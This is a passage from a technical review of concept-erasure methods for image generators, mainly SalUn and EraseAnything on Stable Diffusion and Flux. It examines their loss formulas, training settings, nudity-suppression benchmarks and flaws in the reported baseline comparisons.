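| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate $10^{-5}$, batches of 8 |
| Length | 5 epochs |
| Weight of the remain term, $\beta$ | 0.5 |

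Five epochs take 1,000 updates if the program draws its batches from all 1,600 images pooled together, as in the paper's pseudo-code, or 500 if each update uses eight forget images and eight remain images. For nudity, "random labelling" is a misnomer because the developer deliberately chooses the nearest harmless alternative as the replacement prompt.

A port of SalUn to other software may use different settings. RamailoTech's *Train Config* documents one such port. By default, the port trains for one epoch, only in the cross-attention layers, with a balancing weight of 0.1. It also computes the mask's loss with a guidance scale of 7.5, which isn't in the paper's formula. These defaults are for removing a painting style from a different checkpoint, so a "SalUn" nudity baseline run with them would not be the published method.

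Fan and colleagues' code is public in the Unlearn-Saliency repository of their research group, OPTML Group. Readers who don't want to train a model can use *SalUn Stable Diffusion v1.4 checkpoints* on Hugging Face, which has ready-made U-Nets for nudity and for four object classes (church, garbage truck, parachute and tench, a fish). Another research team converted these files, and they are not byte-identical to the originals, so it is worth checking them against published scores before using them in a comparison.

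### Results on object classes

The main experiment on Stable Diffusion erased the ten Imagenette classes one at a time, with prompts of the form "an image of a garbage truck". A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet checked whether the erased class still appeared, and FID measured the quality of the images of the other nine classes.

One of the two baselines was Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the model so that its cross-attention layers give less weight to the concept's words. Zhang (2023) demonstrated it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by removing Elon Musk, apples and Van Gogh's style. The project's abstract, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists removing harmful or sexual content as an extension and describes a version that users can share as a lightweight patch.

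| Method | Unlearning accuracy, average | Lowest class | FID on the other classes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82% | 98.8% (golf ball) | 1.22 |
| ESD | 99.40% | 96.8% (chain saw) | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54% | 15.4% (golf ball) | 1.30 |

Forget-Me-Not failed at this task, since the classifier still recognised the erased object in more than half of its images. Its best result, 93.8% for cassette players, may be partly due to the classifier confusing them with its "tape player" label.

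SalUn's lead over ESD is much less certain. Both methods erased the target objects almost completely in Fan and colleagues' tests. The percentages all fit a test of 500 images per class. If so, SalUn failed on 9 of 5,000 images and ESD on 30, with 23 of ESD's failures in two classes, chain saws and churches. FID was lower for SalUn in six classes and for ESD in the other four. ESD also did far better here than the 87.4% reported in its own paper, so Fan and colleagues must have tested it under quite different conditions.

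According to the paper's discussion, Forget-Me-Not has the lowest FID, but in the paper's table SalUn has the lowest average. The three values can't be compared with the much higher FIDs measured on COCO captions.

On the small CIFAR-10 generator, Fan and colleagues could also compare SalUn with a model retrained without the class. The retrained model, SalUn and ESD all reached 100% unlearning accuracy. SalUn's FID was 11.21, close to the retrained model's 11.69, while ESD's was 17.37. Fan and colleagues suspect that ESD performs poorly on such small, low-quality images, and the gap was much smaller on Stable Diffusion.

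### The nudity test

For nudity, Fan and colleagues generated images from I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. SalUn had the fewest detections in every category they show. ESD came second, trailing SalUn most on female and male breasts, and Forget-Me-Not was third among the altered models. Forget-Me-Not also did poorly in a later table in *SAEmnesia* (2025), with 424 detected body parts compared with 9 for the paper's own best variant.

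SalUn's result is impressive because its training covered so little. The recipe uses a single short prompt, "a photo of a nude person", while the I2P examples printed in the paper include "a woman enraged, part by Jenny Saville, part by Rembrandt" and a request for concept art of a space station. Few of these examples mention nudity, so a change that suppresses nudity in response to them must affect much more than the training prompt. Developers want this broad effect for safety, but it also makes damage to other pictures more likely.

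The test compared SalUn only with ESD, Forget-Me-Not and the base model, leaving out SLD and UCE. SLD was already an established baseline, since Gandikota and colleagues had run its Weak, Medium and Max settings on I2P when they tested ESD. A claim that SalUn beats SLD or UCE on nudity therefore needs a later source. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) can't support that claim because it covers SLD, UCE, ESD and four other methods but not SalUn.

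The other gap is image quality. Fan and colleagues report FID for their object experiments, but neither FID nor CLIP score for the nudity model. Readers therefore can't tell from the NudeNet counts whether SalUn drew clothed people or degraded the images, and the paper prints images for only ten prompts, which is too few to settle the question.

### Does gradient size find the right weights?

SalUn's central claim is that the gradient identifies the weights tied to a concept, but in theory it could miss some of them. Training stops near a point where the gradients on the training data average out to almost zero, even for important weights. A weight could be essential for drawing naked bodies and still have a gradient near zero because training had already set it to its best value, in which case the mask would freeze it.

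Fan and colleagues offer two experiments in support of the mask. In one, they removed airplanes from the CIFAR-10 generator using either the gradient mask or a random one. With the random mask, some of the "airplane" images were pure noise, and images of several other classes got worse. A random mask is the right control, but the experiment covers one class on a small model, and they report only sample images, without scores.

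The other experiment added the mask to four older unlearning methods for classifiers. For random labelling, the average gap from a retrained model fell from 7.15 to 1.15 percentage points when the forget set was a random tenth of the data. Nearly all of this improvement came from one of the four measures, which tests whether an attacker can tell that an image was in the training data. The gap on that measure fell from 24.48 to 1.51 points, while the gap in unlearning accuracy barely changed (2.37 without the mask, 2.39 with it). Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, hardly benefited from the mask. The experiment only compares results with and without the mask, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from which weights are retrained or from how many.

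In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether SalUn's choice of weights matters in classifiers. They made a ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, using SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask, with everything else equal. In all three cases the model stopped predicting the forgotten class entirely. They then tried to recover the class from the network's internal features, using five example images. On CIFAR-10 this worked for 93.2% of test images with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a model retrained without the class. The choice of weights made no measurable difference, and all three versions retained information about the class.

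They explain this by noting that the last layers held about 92% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries) before masking, so every version mostly changed the same part of the network.

Their further claim, that the masks are hardly specific to a class, is less convincing. They report that masks for different classes overlap heavily, but the overlap they measured means that two such masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% for two random masks. Masks that ignored the class would be almost identical. The low overlap suggests that the masks depend strongly on which images the program used, which could reflect the class or noise.

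One of their extra tests answers the objection about vanishing gradients. They built a mask from averaged squared gradients, which can't cancel out across examples. It shared about 91% of its weights with SalUn's mask on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100, and gave equivalent results. At least in these classifiers, a better measure of importance would have picked nearly the same weights.

Habbati and colleagues don't claim that these findings carry over to Stable Diffusion, and the optimiser is one reason they may not. Their update rule describes plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient barely moves even without a mask. The nudity recipe uses Adam, which rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as the others. Freezing half the weights therefore restricts the model much more than it would under plain gradient descent.

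The remain set could also matter. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) combined SalUn's mask with another unlearning method for classifiers, and the mask improved that method only when no remain data was available. The paper attributes this to the mask keeping irrelevant weights from changing, which remain data already does well enough. In the airplane experiment, Fan and colleagues gave the remain term a weight of only 0.001, so most of the protection may have had to come from the mask. That would reconcile the visible damage from the random mask with the null result in classifiers. The question is still open for nudity, because nobody seems to have published a scored comparison with a random mask.

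Even if the mask finds every weight tied to the concept, it can include weights that also matter for content that should stay. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) points out that SalUn ignores this overlap. Suppose the gradients on the remain set in the four-weight example have sizes of 0.01, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.03. The second weight then matters more to the remain set than to the forget set, but SalUn still selects it. Ranking the weights by the ratio of forget gradient to remain gradient would select the first and third instead. The paper's own method similarly weighs each weight's importance to the forget set against its importance to the remain set. It also applies its mask only to the forgetting part of the update, whereas SalUn masks both parts, so the frozen weights can't help repair damage.

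### Is half a good share?

The paper calls the share of frozen weights the sparsity, so 90% sparsity means only a tenth of the weights can change. Fan and colleagues tested 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on the airplane task. At 10%, the generator stopped producing airplanes but its other images got worse, while at 90% it still produced airplanes. A sparsity of 50% was a reasonable compromise.

The SalUn paper doesn't present freezing 50% of the weights as a universal setting. In its classifier experiments, the best share of frozen weights rose with the amount of data to forget. The nudity recipe reuses the 50% from these tests, and it isn't obvious how to apply the trend, because 800 generated pictures stand in for an unknown number of real ones. Someone who runs SalUn as a baseline for nudity should try at least one higher share, since freezing more weights is the most direct way to reduce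 damage.

A fixed mask works less well when the removal task is larger. *Sculpting Memory* (2025) tested several methods on erasing three, six or all ten Imagenette classes together. Among the existing methods, SalUn forgot the classes most thoroughly, but many of its images were noisy or chaotic. SalUn computes its mask from the base model, and the weights that matter most may change over hundreds of updates, so the paper proposes a mask that changes during training.

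### What the remain set protects

For removing nudity, the remain term uses 800 pictures of clothed people, all from one prompt. This set protects the related concept most at risk, since a model that is unlearning nudity could easily lose the ability to draw people at all. It contains no prompts for animals, buildings, landscapes or paintings, so the only safeguards for those are the frozen half of the weights and the short training run.

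The remain images also vary much less than real photographs of clothed people, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated them all from one plain phrase. Training on them for five epochs can pull the model towards that narrow range.

Later measurements suggest that these safeguards are too weak. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports perfect unlearning accuracy for SalUn on nudity but an FID of 67.9. The replacement prompt alone is unlikely to be the cause, because *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024) used almost the same one, "a person wearing clothes", in a variant of its fine-tuning method EraseDiff and reports an FID of 19.55 and a CLIP score of 30.31. The two FIDs come from different papers and may not share a reference set, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the rest of SalUn's procedure is responsible. The easiest change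 to test is a broader remain set, such as one that adds pictures from a few hundred ordinary captions to the 800 clothed people.

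## EraseAnything: removing concepts from Flux and similar transformer models

Flux is a newer, flow-based design without the separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits in Stable Diffusion. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe *EraseAnything* in their conference abstract as the first method developed specifically for flow-based generators. It trains a small LoRA adapter on Flux.1 [dev], a 12-billion-parameter model with public weights. Two loss terms remove the concept and two are meant to protect everything else. The successor, *EraseAnything++*, keeps the four terms but changes how training balances them. Both papers contain errors in their printed formulas, including one that reverses a loss, so anyone reimplementing the methods faithfully can't simply copy the formulas.

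### How Flux differs from Stable Diffusion

To train Flux's velocity prediction, its developers mixed the latent $z$ of a training image with random noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and the network learned the direction of that line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-z.$$

Generation starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and runs backwards, subtracting a small multiple of the predicted velocity at each step. Rearranging the two equations gives $v=(\epsilon-x_t)/(1-t)$, so for a given noisy latent, a velocity prediction and a noise prediction contain the same information. Methods that compare two noise predictions can therefore compare two velocities instead, but the difference between the velocities is twice the difference between the noise predictions at $t=0.5$ and ten times at $t=0.9$.

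Flux also handles the prompt differently, putting text tokens and image tokens in one sequence and letting every token attend to every other. For a 512 by 512 picture, the sequence has 256 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, so each of the 24 attention heads computes a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix. The column for a word shows how strongly each part of the image draws on it, much as in cross-attention. Gao and colleagues describe 1,280 as the text length plus the "head dimension" and show the text and image arrays joined along their last dimension, but the length comes to 1,280 only if the arrays are joined along the token dimension.

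The first blocks of the network, called dual-stream blocks, have separate query, key and value matrices for text and image tokens. In the Diffusers library, the text matrices are named `add_q_proj`, `add_k_proj` and `add_v_proj`. Text tokens attend to the image and to each other, so their vectors change from block to block, whereas every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion uses the same text vectors.

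This mixing makes it hard to remove a word by editing its column alone. Gao and colleagues first tried setting the target word's column to zero, which worked on simple prompts. Misspellings such as "Nikke" brought the concept back because the program no longer found the word. When a prompt repeated a brand name, the brand appeared even after they zeroed all of its columns. The surrounding tokens probably already carried the word's meaning from the text encoder or earlier blocks.

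Flux uses two text encoders. CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which is combined with the step number to adjust the network's layers. T5, an encoder trained on text alone, supplies the text tokens. Gao and colleagues compared T5's vector for "nude" with its vectors for the more than 30,000 entries in its vocabulary. The nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl", while three chatbots suggested words such as "naked", "bare" and "unclothed". The test puts T5 at some disadvantage, because T5 is designed for sentences and the ranking could not include synonyms that it splits into several pieces. It still shows that comparing single-word T5 vectors is a poor way to find words related to a concept. Searching the vocabulary repeatedly would also be slow, because T5's output for a prompt is about 18 times as large as CLIP's.

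### Porting UCE, SalUn and SLD

UCE's formula assumes that each matrix it edits receives a fixed vector for each concept. In Flux, only the linear layer through which the T5 vectors enter the transformer meets this condition. In later layers, the text vectors depend on the image, the denoising step and the rest of the prompt, so no single calculation can map a concept exactly to its target. UCE's edits also affect words whose vectors correlate with the edited one. Given the T5 neighbours, an edit to "nude" might therefore affect "deer" more than "naked".

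Gao and colleagues' port of UCE also edits different matrices from the original. They found the value matrices too numerically sensitive to change, so they adapted ESD, UCE and a third method, MACE, to edit queries and keys in the dual-stream blocks. They describe the originals as editing queries and values, but UCE edits keys and values. With the values frozen, an edit can change how much attention a word receives but can't directly change what the word contributes to a patch that attends to it. The ported UCE lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 30.87 to 24.56, though other versions of UCE on Flux might not show the same drop. Kumar and colleagues also ran UCE on Flux, so a paper that reports such a baseline needs to name the edited layers.

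SalUn's loss can be used on Flux by replacing noise predictions with velocities, but the model's size is an obstacle. Flux has 12 billion parameters, so at two bytes per number, the weights, their gradients and the Adam optimiser's two running averages take 96 GB, more than the 80 GB card that Gao and colleagues used. Restricting the mask to some layers saves memory but changes the method, since half of the attention weights is far less than half of the model's weights. *EraseAnything++* includes SalUn among its Flux baselines, but its main text doesn't specify which layers the mask covered.

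SLD is the hardest to port, because Flux.1 [dev] doesn't run ordinary classifier-free guidance. Its developers used guidance distillation, which trains a model to produce in one pass the result that guidance would have given. The guidance strength $g$ becomes an extra input. An operator can still run the model with an empty prompt and with the unsafe-concept text, but each step then takes three passes instead of one. The scale changes too. Writing $v_S$ and $v_\varnothing$ for the unguided predictions, an accurately distilled model gives

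$$v(S;g)-v(\varnothing;g)\approx g\,(v_S-v_\varnothing).$$

The unsafe direction is therefore already multiplied by the guidance strength, and the factor $1/(1-t)$ enlarges it further at noisy steps. SLD's threshold of 0.025 would have a different effect at every step, so SLD's published presets don't carry over to Flux.

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), which *FlowErase-RL* uses as a baseline, does a similar job without this improvisation. DVE subtracts the velocity for the unwanted concept from the velocity for a harmless "anchor" text and scales the result to a direction $u$ of length 1. The dot product $s=v\cdot u$ then measures how far the velocity $v$ for the user's prompt points along $u$. If $s$ falls below a threshold $b$, which is zero or negative, DVE adds $\gamma(b-s)\,u$ to the velocity. At $\gamma=1$ this raises $s$ exactly to $b$. DVE applies one test to the whole latent,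 while SLD tests each element separately. DVE also acts during the early generation steps, which SLD's warm-up usually leaves unchanged.

### The two losses that remove the concept

The first removal term is the ESD loss for velocities, which *EraseAnything++* prints as

$$\mathcal{L}_{esd}=\mathbb{E}\left\|v_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x_t,c,t)-\Big(v_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\big[v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big]\Big)\right\|_2^2,$$

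where $\theta$ stands for the frozen base weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the adapter. The target describes the same change as ESD's target for noise, because its coefficients, $1+\eta$ and $-\eta$, add up to 1. The loss does weight the steps differently. An equal error in the implied noise counts 25 times as much at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.5$.

The 2025 paper gives a different term, which subtracts $\eta\,\|v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\|_2^2$ from the adapted model's velocity. This can't be right, because the velocity is an array and the squared norm is a single number. *FlowErase-RL* repeats the subtraction in its description of EraseAnything and adds an outer norm. Read literally, its version would train every element of the velocity towards the same positive number, with no direction away from the concept. Implementations should use the successor's formula instead.

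Distilled guidance can also make the ESD loss less effective. On Stable Diffusion, guidance at 7.5 multiplies the push away from the concept that ESD has trained into the model. Flux.1 [dev] uses its prediction without this multiplication, so the push is only as large as the training target made it. The guidance input during training therefore matters too, because the bracketed difference is about 3.5 times as large at $g=3.5$ as at $g=1$. This may partly explain why the plain ESD port only reduced the number of detected body parts from the base model's 605 to 506 in Gao and colleagues' test. Anyone who trains ESD on Flux should report both $g$ and $\eta$.

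The other removal term penalises attention to the target word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{attn}=\sum_{j=\text{start}}^{\text{end}} W_{attn}[:,:,j],$$

where $j$ runs over the word's tokens. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so lowering one column shifts attention to other tokens. The formula still leaves one value per head and row, which the program must add up or average. With 24 heads and 1,280 rows, the sum is 30,720 times as large as the average. The successor's weight of 0.01 for this term is therefore hard to reuse without checking the code.

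Gao and colleagues found that the adapter overfitted when the target word always stood in the same position, so they shuffle the words of the training sentence at each iteration and look up the target's new position. To justify this, they gave Flux scrambled versions of a sexual prompt and found that the images kept the main attributes. But they also report that the results "oscillated between sensitive and regular content", so word order had some effect on the content they wanted to remove. Shuffling is even riskier for relationships, which EraseAnything also erases, because it removes the difference between "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup".

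### The two losses meant to protect other content

One protective term is an ordinary training loss. In the 2025 version, Flux generates 6 to 10 images from a fixed prompt such as "a nude girl", and the adapter learns to predict the velocities that lead to them. The purpose is to keep the girl while removing the nudity. But as described, the loss pairs the full prompt with images that match it, so it trains the adapter to draw the nudity that the ESD term is meant to remove.

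The successor's formula avoids this conflict by asking the adapted model to match the base model on a preservation prompt $c_p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{lora}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Delta v(x_t,c_p,t)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \Delta v=v_{\theta+\Delta\theta}-v_\theta.$$

Its text still repeats the recipe with the 6 to 10 images. An implementer should follow the formula and leave the target word out of $c_p$.

The other term is the "reverse self-contrastive" loss. For each training sentence, the program replaces the target word with a synonym and then, separately, with each of three unrelated words. It runs all versions from the same starting noise and extracts the attention map of the word in question at a noisy step, when the picture's layout is forming. The target's map $F$ should move away from the synonym's map $F^{syn}$ and towards the unrelated words' maps $F^{k_i}$. The printed loss is

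$$\mathcal{L}_{rsc}=\log\frac{\sum_i\exp(F\cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)}{\exp(F\cdot F^{syn}/\tau)},$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.07. A low temperature makes the loss concentrate on whichever unrelated map is most similar to the target's.

Minimising this formula does the opposite of what Gao and colleagues intend. Suppose $F$ has a dot product of 0.14 with the synonym's map and 0.07 with each of the three others. The loss is $\log(3e/e^2)\approx0.10$. If training works as intended and the two values swap, the loss rises to $\log(3e^2/e)\approx2.10$. An optimiser would therefore pull "nude" towards "naked" and away from the unrelated words.

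The paper's appendix shows where the error arises. It starts from the ordinary contrastive loss, $-\log(a/b)$, where $a$ is the synonym's term and $b$ is the sum over the unrelated words. To reverse this loss, Gao and colleagues swap $a$ and $b$ but also drop the minus sign. Since $-\log(a/b)=\log(b/a)$, the two changes cancel and the "reverse" loss equals the ordinary one. *EraseAnything++* and *FlowErase-RL* print the same sign. The expression needs a minus sign in front to match the stated aim.

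The successor's experiments suggest that the code may already have the correct sign. NudeNet detected 182 exposed body parts on I2P when training included the synonym and 251 when it did not. A loss that pulled "nude" towards "naked" should not have helped suppress nudity. The successor's code is public, so anyone running the baseline can check the sign before training.

Both papers tested the losses on 100 celebrities, erasing 50 and keeping 50. The 2025 paper reports how often a trained classifier recognised each group, and the successor reports CLIP scores. On both measures, lower is better for the erased group and higher is better for the kept group.

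| Losses | 2025: erased | 2025: kept | 2026: erased | 2026: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD + attention | 15.3% | 82.1% | 19.2 | 23.5 |
| ESD + preservation | 20.5% | 77.9% | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| ESD + contrastive | 16.1% | 85.6% | 21.5 | 27.1 |
| All four | 14.9% | 88.5% | 20.1 | 28.2 |

In the 2025 test, ESD with the preservation loss had the worst result for both groups. In the 2026 test, it preserved the other celebrities best but barely removed the targets. The change in the formula could explain this reversal, although the optimisation and the measure also changed.

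### The training loop and its settings

Each iteration of EraseAnything (2025) starts with a sentence that contains the target word. The program shuffles the sentence, finds the word's tokens, and updates the adapter once with the ESD and attention losses. The paper calls this step the lower level. In the upper level, the program fetches the synonym and the unrelated words, then updates the same adapter with the preservation and contrastive losses.

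The paper presents this as bi-level optimisation, in which an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one. Both levels train the same adapter, whereas the outer problem would normally have its own variables, so solving the inner problem completely would leave little to adjust in the outer one. In practice the method alternates between two losses, and the learning rates largely determine the balance between them.

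The successor changes some of the settings, and papers that cite "EraseAnything" may mean either version. The 2025 column follows the preprint.

| Setting | EraseAnything (2025) | EraseAnything++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Flux.1 [dev] | Flux.1 [dev] |
| Training | 1,000 steps, AdamW, batch size 1 | The same |
| Sampling | 28 steps | 28 steps |
| Guidance factor $\eta$ in the ESD loss | 1 | 2 |
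| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated words per iteration | 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 for removal, 0.0005 for protection | 0.001 |
| Weights of the attention and contrastive losses | Not stated | 0.01 and 1.0 |
| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ for preservation loss | – | 0.05 |

Both versions train LoRA matrices on the text-side query and key matrices, `add_q_proj` and `add_k_proj`, in the dual-stream blocks. An appendix to the 2025 paper also mentions the image-side matrices, but the implementation section lists only the text-side ones. The adapter takes up 3.57 MB per concept, which fits a LoRA rank of 4 stored as 32-bit numbers. Flux has 19 dual-stream blocks, each with two 3,072 by 3,072 matrices to adapt, so rank 4 requires 933,888 trained numbers, or about 0.008% of the model's parameter count.

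The base model can also differ between papers. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran their comparison with 12 sampling steps on FLUX.1 Schnell, which has the same architecture as Flux.1 [dev]. They report the same EraseAnything figures as *FlowErase-RL*, so the two papers aren't independent tests. On Schnell, EraseAnything left 60% of the base model's nudity detections, which isn't interchangeable with the 33% that the original paper reports for Flux.1 [dev].

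### What EraseAnything++ changed

The 2025 method gives protection the same say throughout training, whether or not the erasure is doing any harm. *EraseAnything++* replaces this fixed trade-off with a limit on how fast the preservation loss may rise. Let $L_e$ be the combined removal loss, $L_p$ the combined preservation loss and $d$ the direction of an update, which changes the weights by $-\alpha d$. The method solves

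$$\max_d\;\nabla L_e\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla L_p\cdot d\ge-\varepsilon.$$

The solution is

$$d=\nabla L_e+\lambda\nabla L_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-\nabla L_p\cdot\nabla L_e-\varepsilon}{\|\nabla L_p\|^2}\right).$$

If the erasure step raises the preservation loss by no more than the tolerance, $\lambda$ is zero and training follows only the erasure gradient. Otherwise, the method adds just enough of the preservation gradient to keep the increase within the tolerance.

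For example, take $\nabla L_e=(1,0)$, $\nabla L_p=(-0.6,0.8)$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The dot product of the gradients is −0.6, so $\lambda=0.55$ and $d=(0.67,0.44)$. The preservation loss rises at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.6, and the update keeps 67% of the original progress on erasure. If the gradients were exact opposites and the tolerance were zero, $d$ would be zero and training would stop. A small positive tolerance prevents this.

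Calculating both gradients at every step would require two backward passes. The practical version instead adjusts $\lambda$ according to the last change in the preservation loss:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\!\left(0,\;\lambda_t-\beta\left[\frac{L_p(\theta_t)-L_p(\theta_{t+1})}{\alpha}+\varepsilon\right]\right),$$

with $\beta=0.1$. It then makes one backward pass on $L_e+\lambda_{t+1}L_p$. The published algorithm computes this change before the update that produces $\theta_{t+1}$, so an implementation has to use the change from the previous step.

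At the default settings, the permitted rise is only 0.00005 per step ($\alpha\varepsilon$). If the program measures the two losses on different prompts or with different noise, chance differences could easily be larger than that, and dividing by $\alpha$ multiplies them by 1,000. It should use the same batch and noise for both. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but training uses AdamW, which rescales them, so the paper's limit on total preservation damage is only a rough guide.

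The evidence that a fixed weight works worse comes from the celebrity test. With a preservation weight of 0.1, the CLIP scores were 18.5 for erased celebrities and 22.5 for kept ones. With a weight of 10, they were 28.6 and 28.9, so the method erased almost nothing. The constrained version scored 20.1 and 28.2, erasing nearly as much as the low weight and preserving nearly as much as the high one. But the two fixed weights differ by a factor of 100, and an intermediate value such as 1 might have come close to the constrained result.

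PCGrad and MGDA, two general methods for training on conflicting goals, erased less than the constrained version, with scores of 24.1 and 25.8 for the erased celebrities. Both methods treat erasure and preservation symmetrically and compute updates that serve both. Concept erasure needs an asymmetric rule that tolerates some loss of preservation but not a failure to erase.

The successor's gain in nudity removal may come mostly from doubling $\eta$ from 1 to 2, rather than from the constraint. With the larger $\eta$, the successor reports 182 detected body parts, compared with 199 for the original. With $\eta$ set to 1, it left 231, more than the original at the same value, although its FID and CLIP score were slightly better. The constraint seems to have improved preservation at the expense of erasure, which the larger $\eta$ then restored.

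The tolerance $\varepsilon$ involves a similar trade-off. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 reduced the detections from 236 to 160 but worsened FID from 21.43 to 22.83. The default of 0.05 is a compromise between fewer detections and better FID, so a comparison with another method should include more than one value of $\varepsilon$.

### The words the method depends on

EraseAnything needs words that identify the concept, because its attention penalty must locate them in the prompt and its contrastive loss must replace them. "Nude" and "Van Gogh" work, but prompts that only imply nudity contain no obvious token to suppress. The adapter can still affect these prompts because it changes matrices that process every text token, but neither word-based loss directly trains the adapter on such prompts.

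Gao and colleagues choose the unrelated words by asking GPT-4o for words with no relation, a distant relation and a moderate relation to the target, then drawing one from each group. For "nude", GPT-4o's answers included "cloud", "hot" and "portrait". The synonym comes from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. *EraseAnything++* tested how much these choices matter by counting body parts on I2P and measuring quality on 10,000 COCO captions.

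| Words used in training | Detected body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's words and a synonym | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| Words from a small open model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) and a synonym | 190 | 22.26 | 29.97 |
| Random nouns and a synonym | 186 | 22.68 | 29.81 |
| A synonym but no chosen unrelated words | 181 | 23.08 | 29.54 |
| GPT-4o's words but no synonym | 251 | 21.72 | 30.30 |

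The synonym accounts for much of the removal, and the unrelated words mainly protect quality. GPT-4o isn't essential, since even the small model's choices gave better quality than random nouns. According to the paper, language models find words that could plausibly replace the target in a sentence, but some of GPT-4o's suggestions don't fit. For example, "a cloud girl" isn't a natural prompt.

These COCO scores don't measure whether the chosen words protected swimwear, medical drawings or classical sculpture. A developer who needs to keep those should include them in the preservation prompts and test them separately.

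## The four methods side by side on unsafe prompts

Neither of two broad comparisons from 2026 tests all four methods on the same base model. *EraseAnything++* compares UCE, SalUn and EraseAnything on Flux.1 [dev]. Zhou and colleagues compare SLD, UCE and SalUn on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then UCE and EraseAnything on Flux and on Stable Diffusion 3, another flow-based transformer. Ranking all four from these papers therefore means combining results from different generators, and a method can behave quite differently when ported to a new one. For example, SalUn removed almost all nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but left a third of the detected body parts on Flux.

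### UCE, SalUn and EraseAnything on Flux

*EraseAnything++* tests for nudity by generating images from the 4,703 I2P prompts and counting exposed body parts with NudeNet. It measures image quality with 10,000 COCO captions. The comparison leaves out SLD, probably because SLD is hard to port to Flux. The last column below is a recount that includes only buttocks, female breasts and genitalia.

| Method | All detected parts | FID | CLIP score | Buttocks, female breasts and genitalia |
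|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 [dev], unaltered | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 | 200 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 | 50 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 | 40 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 | 59 |
| SalUn | 208 | 22.84 | 28.96 | 49 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 | 87 |

Among the three older methods, UCE has the fewest detections in the full count and SalUn the most. In the recount, SalUn has the fewest, one fewer than UCE, and EraseAnything now has the most. These rankings aren't firm, because a count of about 50 typically varies by about seven when the seeds change. A gap of ten could easily be chance, so the three older methods are practically tied on suppression.

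SalUn's total also obscures large differences between body parts. Detections of female breasts fell from 152 to 29, but male breasts rose from 28 to 39 and male genitalia stayed at 10, so this version of SalUn would not help a publisher who also wants to suppress male nudity. Armpit detections fell from 147 to 8, while feet fell only from 62 to 55.

The methods suppress unsafe content to a similar degree, so the main difference is image quality, where EraseAnything looks clearly best. Its FID and CLIP score are both close to the base model's. SalUn is somewhat worse, and UCE is much worse. However, this conclusion depends on reliable baseline results, and the UCE results have two problems.

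### What is wrong with the UCE baseline

The original UCE edits keys and values, but the port in the 2025 EraseAnything paper edits queries and keys. *EraseAnything++* repeats that paper's counts for the base model and ESD-x (605 and 506), so it probably reuses the UCE port.

Leaving out the values is a serious change. When Zhou and colleagues swapped attention data between prompts about a cat and a dog on Flux, swapping the keys changed the pictures little, but swapping the values turned one animal into the other. In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) also chose the value projections when they adapted their LoRA method to Flux. An edit that leaves the values alone may therefore disturb much of the picture before it removes the concept.

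The quality scores fit this explanation. UCE lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions by 6.3 points in the EraseAnything team's test, but by only 0.7 (from 26.75 to 26.09) in the Flux test by Zhou and colleagues. The two papers may use different CLIP versions and captions, but that can hardly explain a ninefold difference, so they must have tested two very different edits under the name "UCE".

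The second problem is that UCE's detection counts for Flux may come from a different model. The UCE row for Flux has 28 armpits, 59 bellies, 7 buttocks, 28 feet, 34 female breasts, 5 female genitalia, 8 male breasts and 4 male genitalia. The comparison published with MACE, a 2024 erasure method, has a UCE row for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 29, 62, 7, 29, 35, 5, 11 and 4 in the same categories. No category differs by more than three. Even two runs of the same model with different seeds would rarely match this closely in all eight categories, and Flux has a different architecture and a different main text encoder. The match doesn't prove that the row came from Stable Diffusion, but UCE's lead on Flux.1 [dev] deserves little weight until someone reruns the test.

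The evidence of copying is much stronger in the paper's test on artists' styles, which erases 100 artists and keeps another 100. For six baselines, including UCE and both versions of ESD, the scores for erased and kept artists match the MACE paper's Stable Diffusion 1.4 results to the second decimal. UCE, for example, scores 21.31 for erased artists and 25.70 for kept ones in both papers. Twelve identical scores from two different generators can't be a coincidence. EraseAnything++ has the highest combined score in this table, 6.61 against MACE's 5.99, but its score is for Flux and MACE's is for Stable Diffusion.

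### Independent tests of EraseAnything

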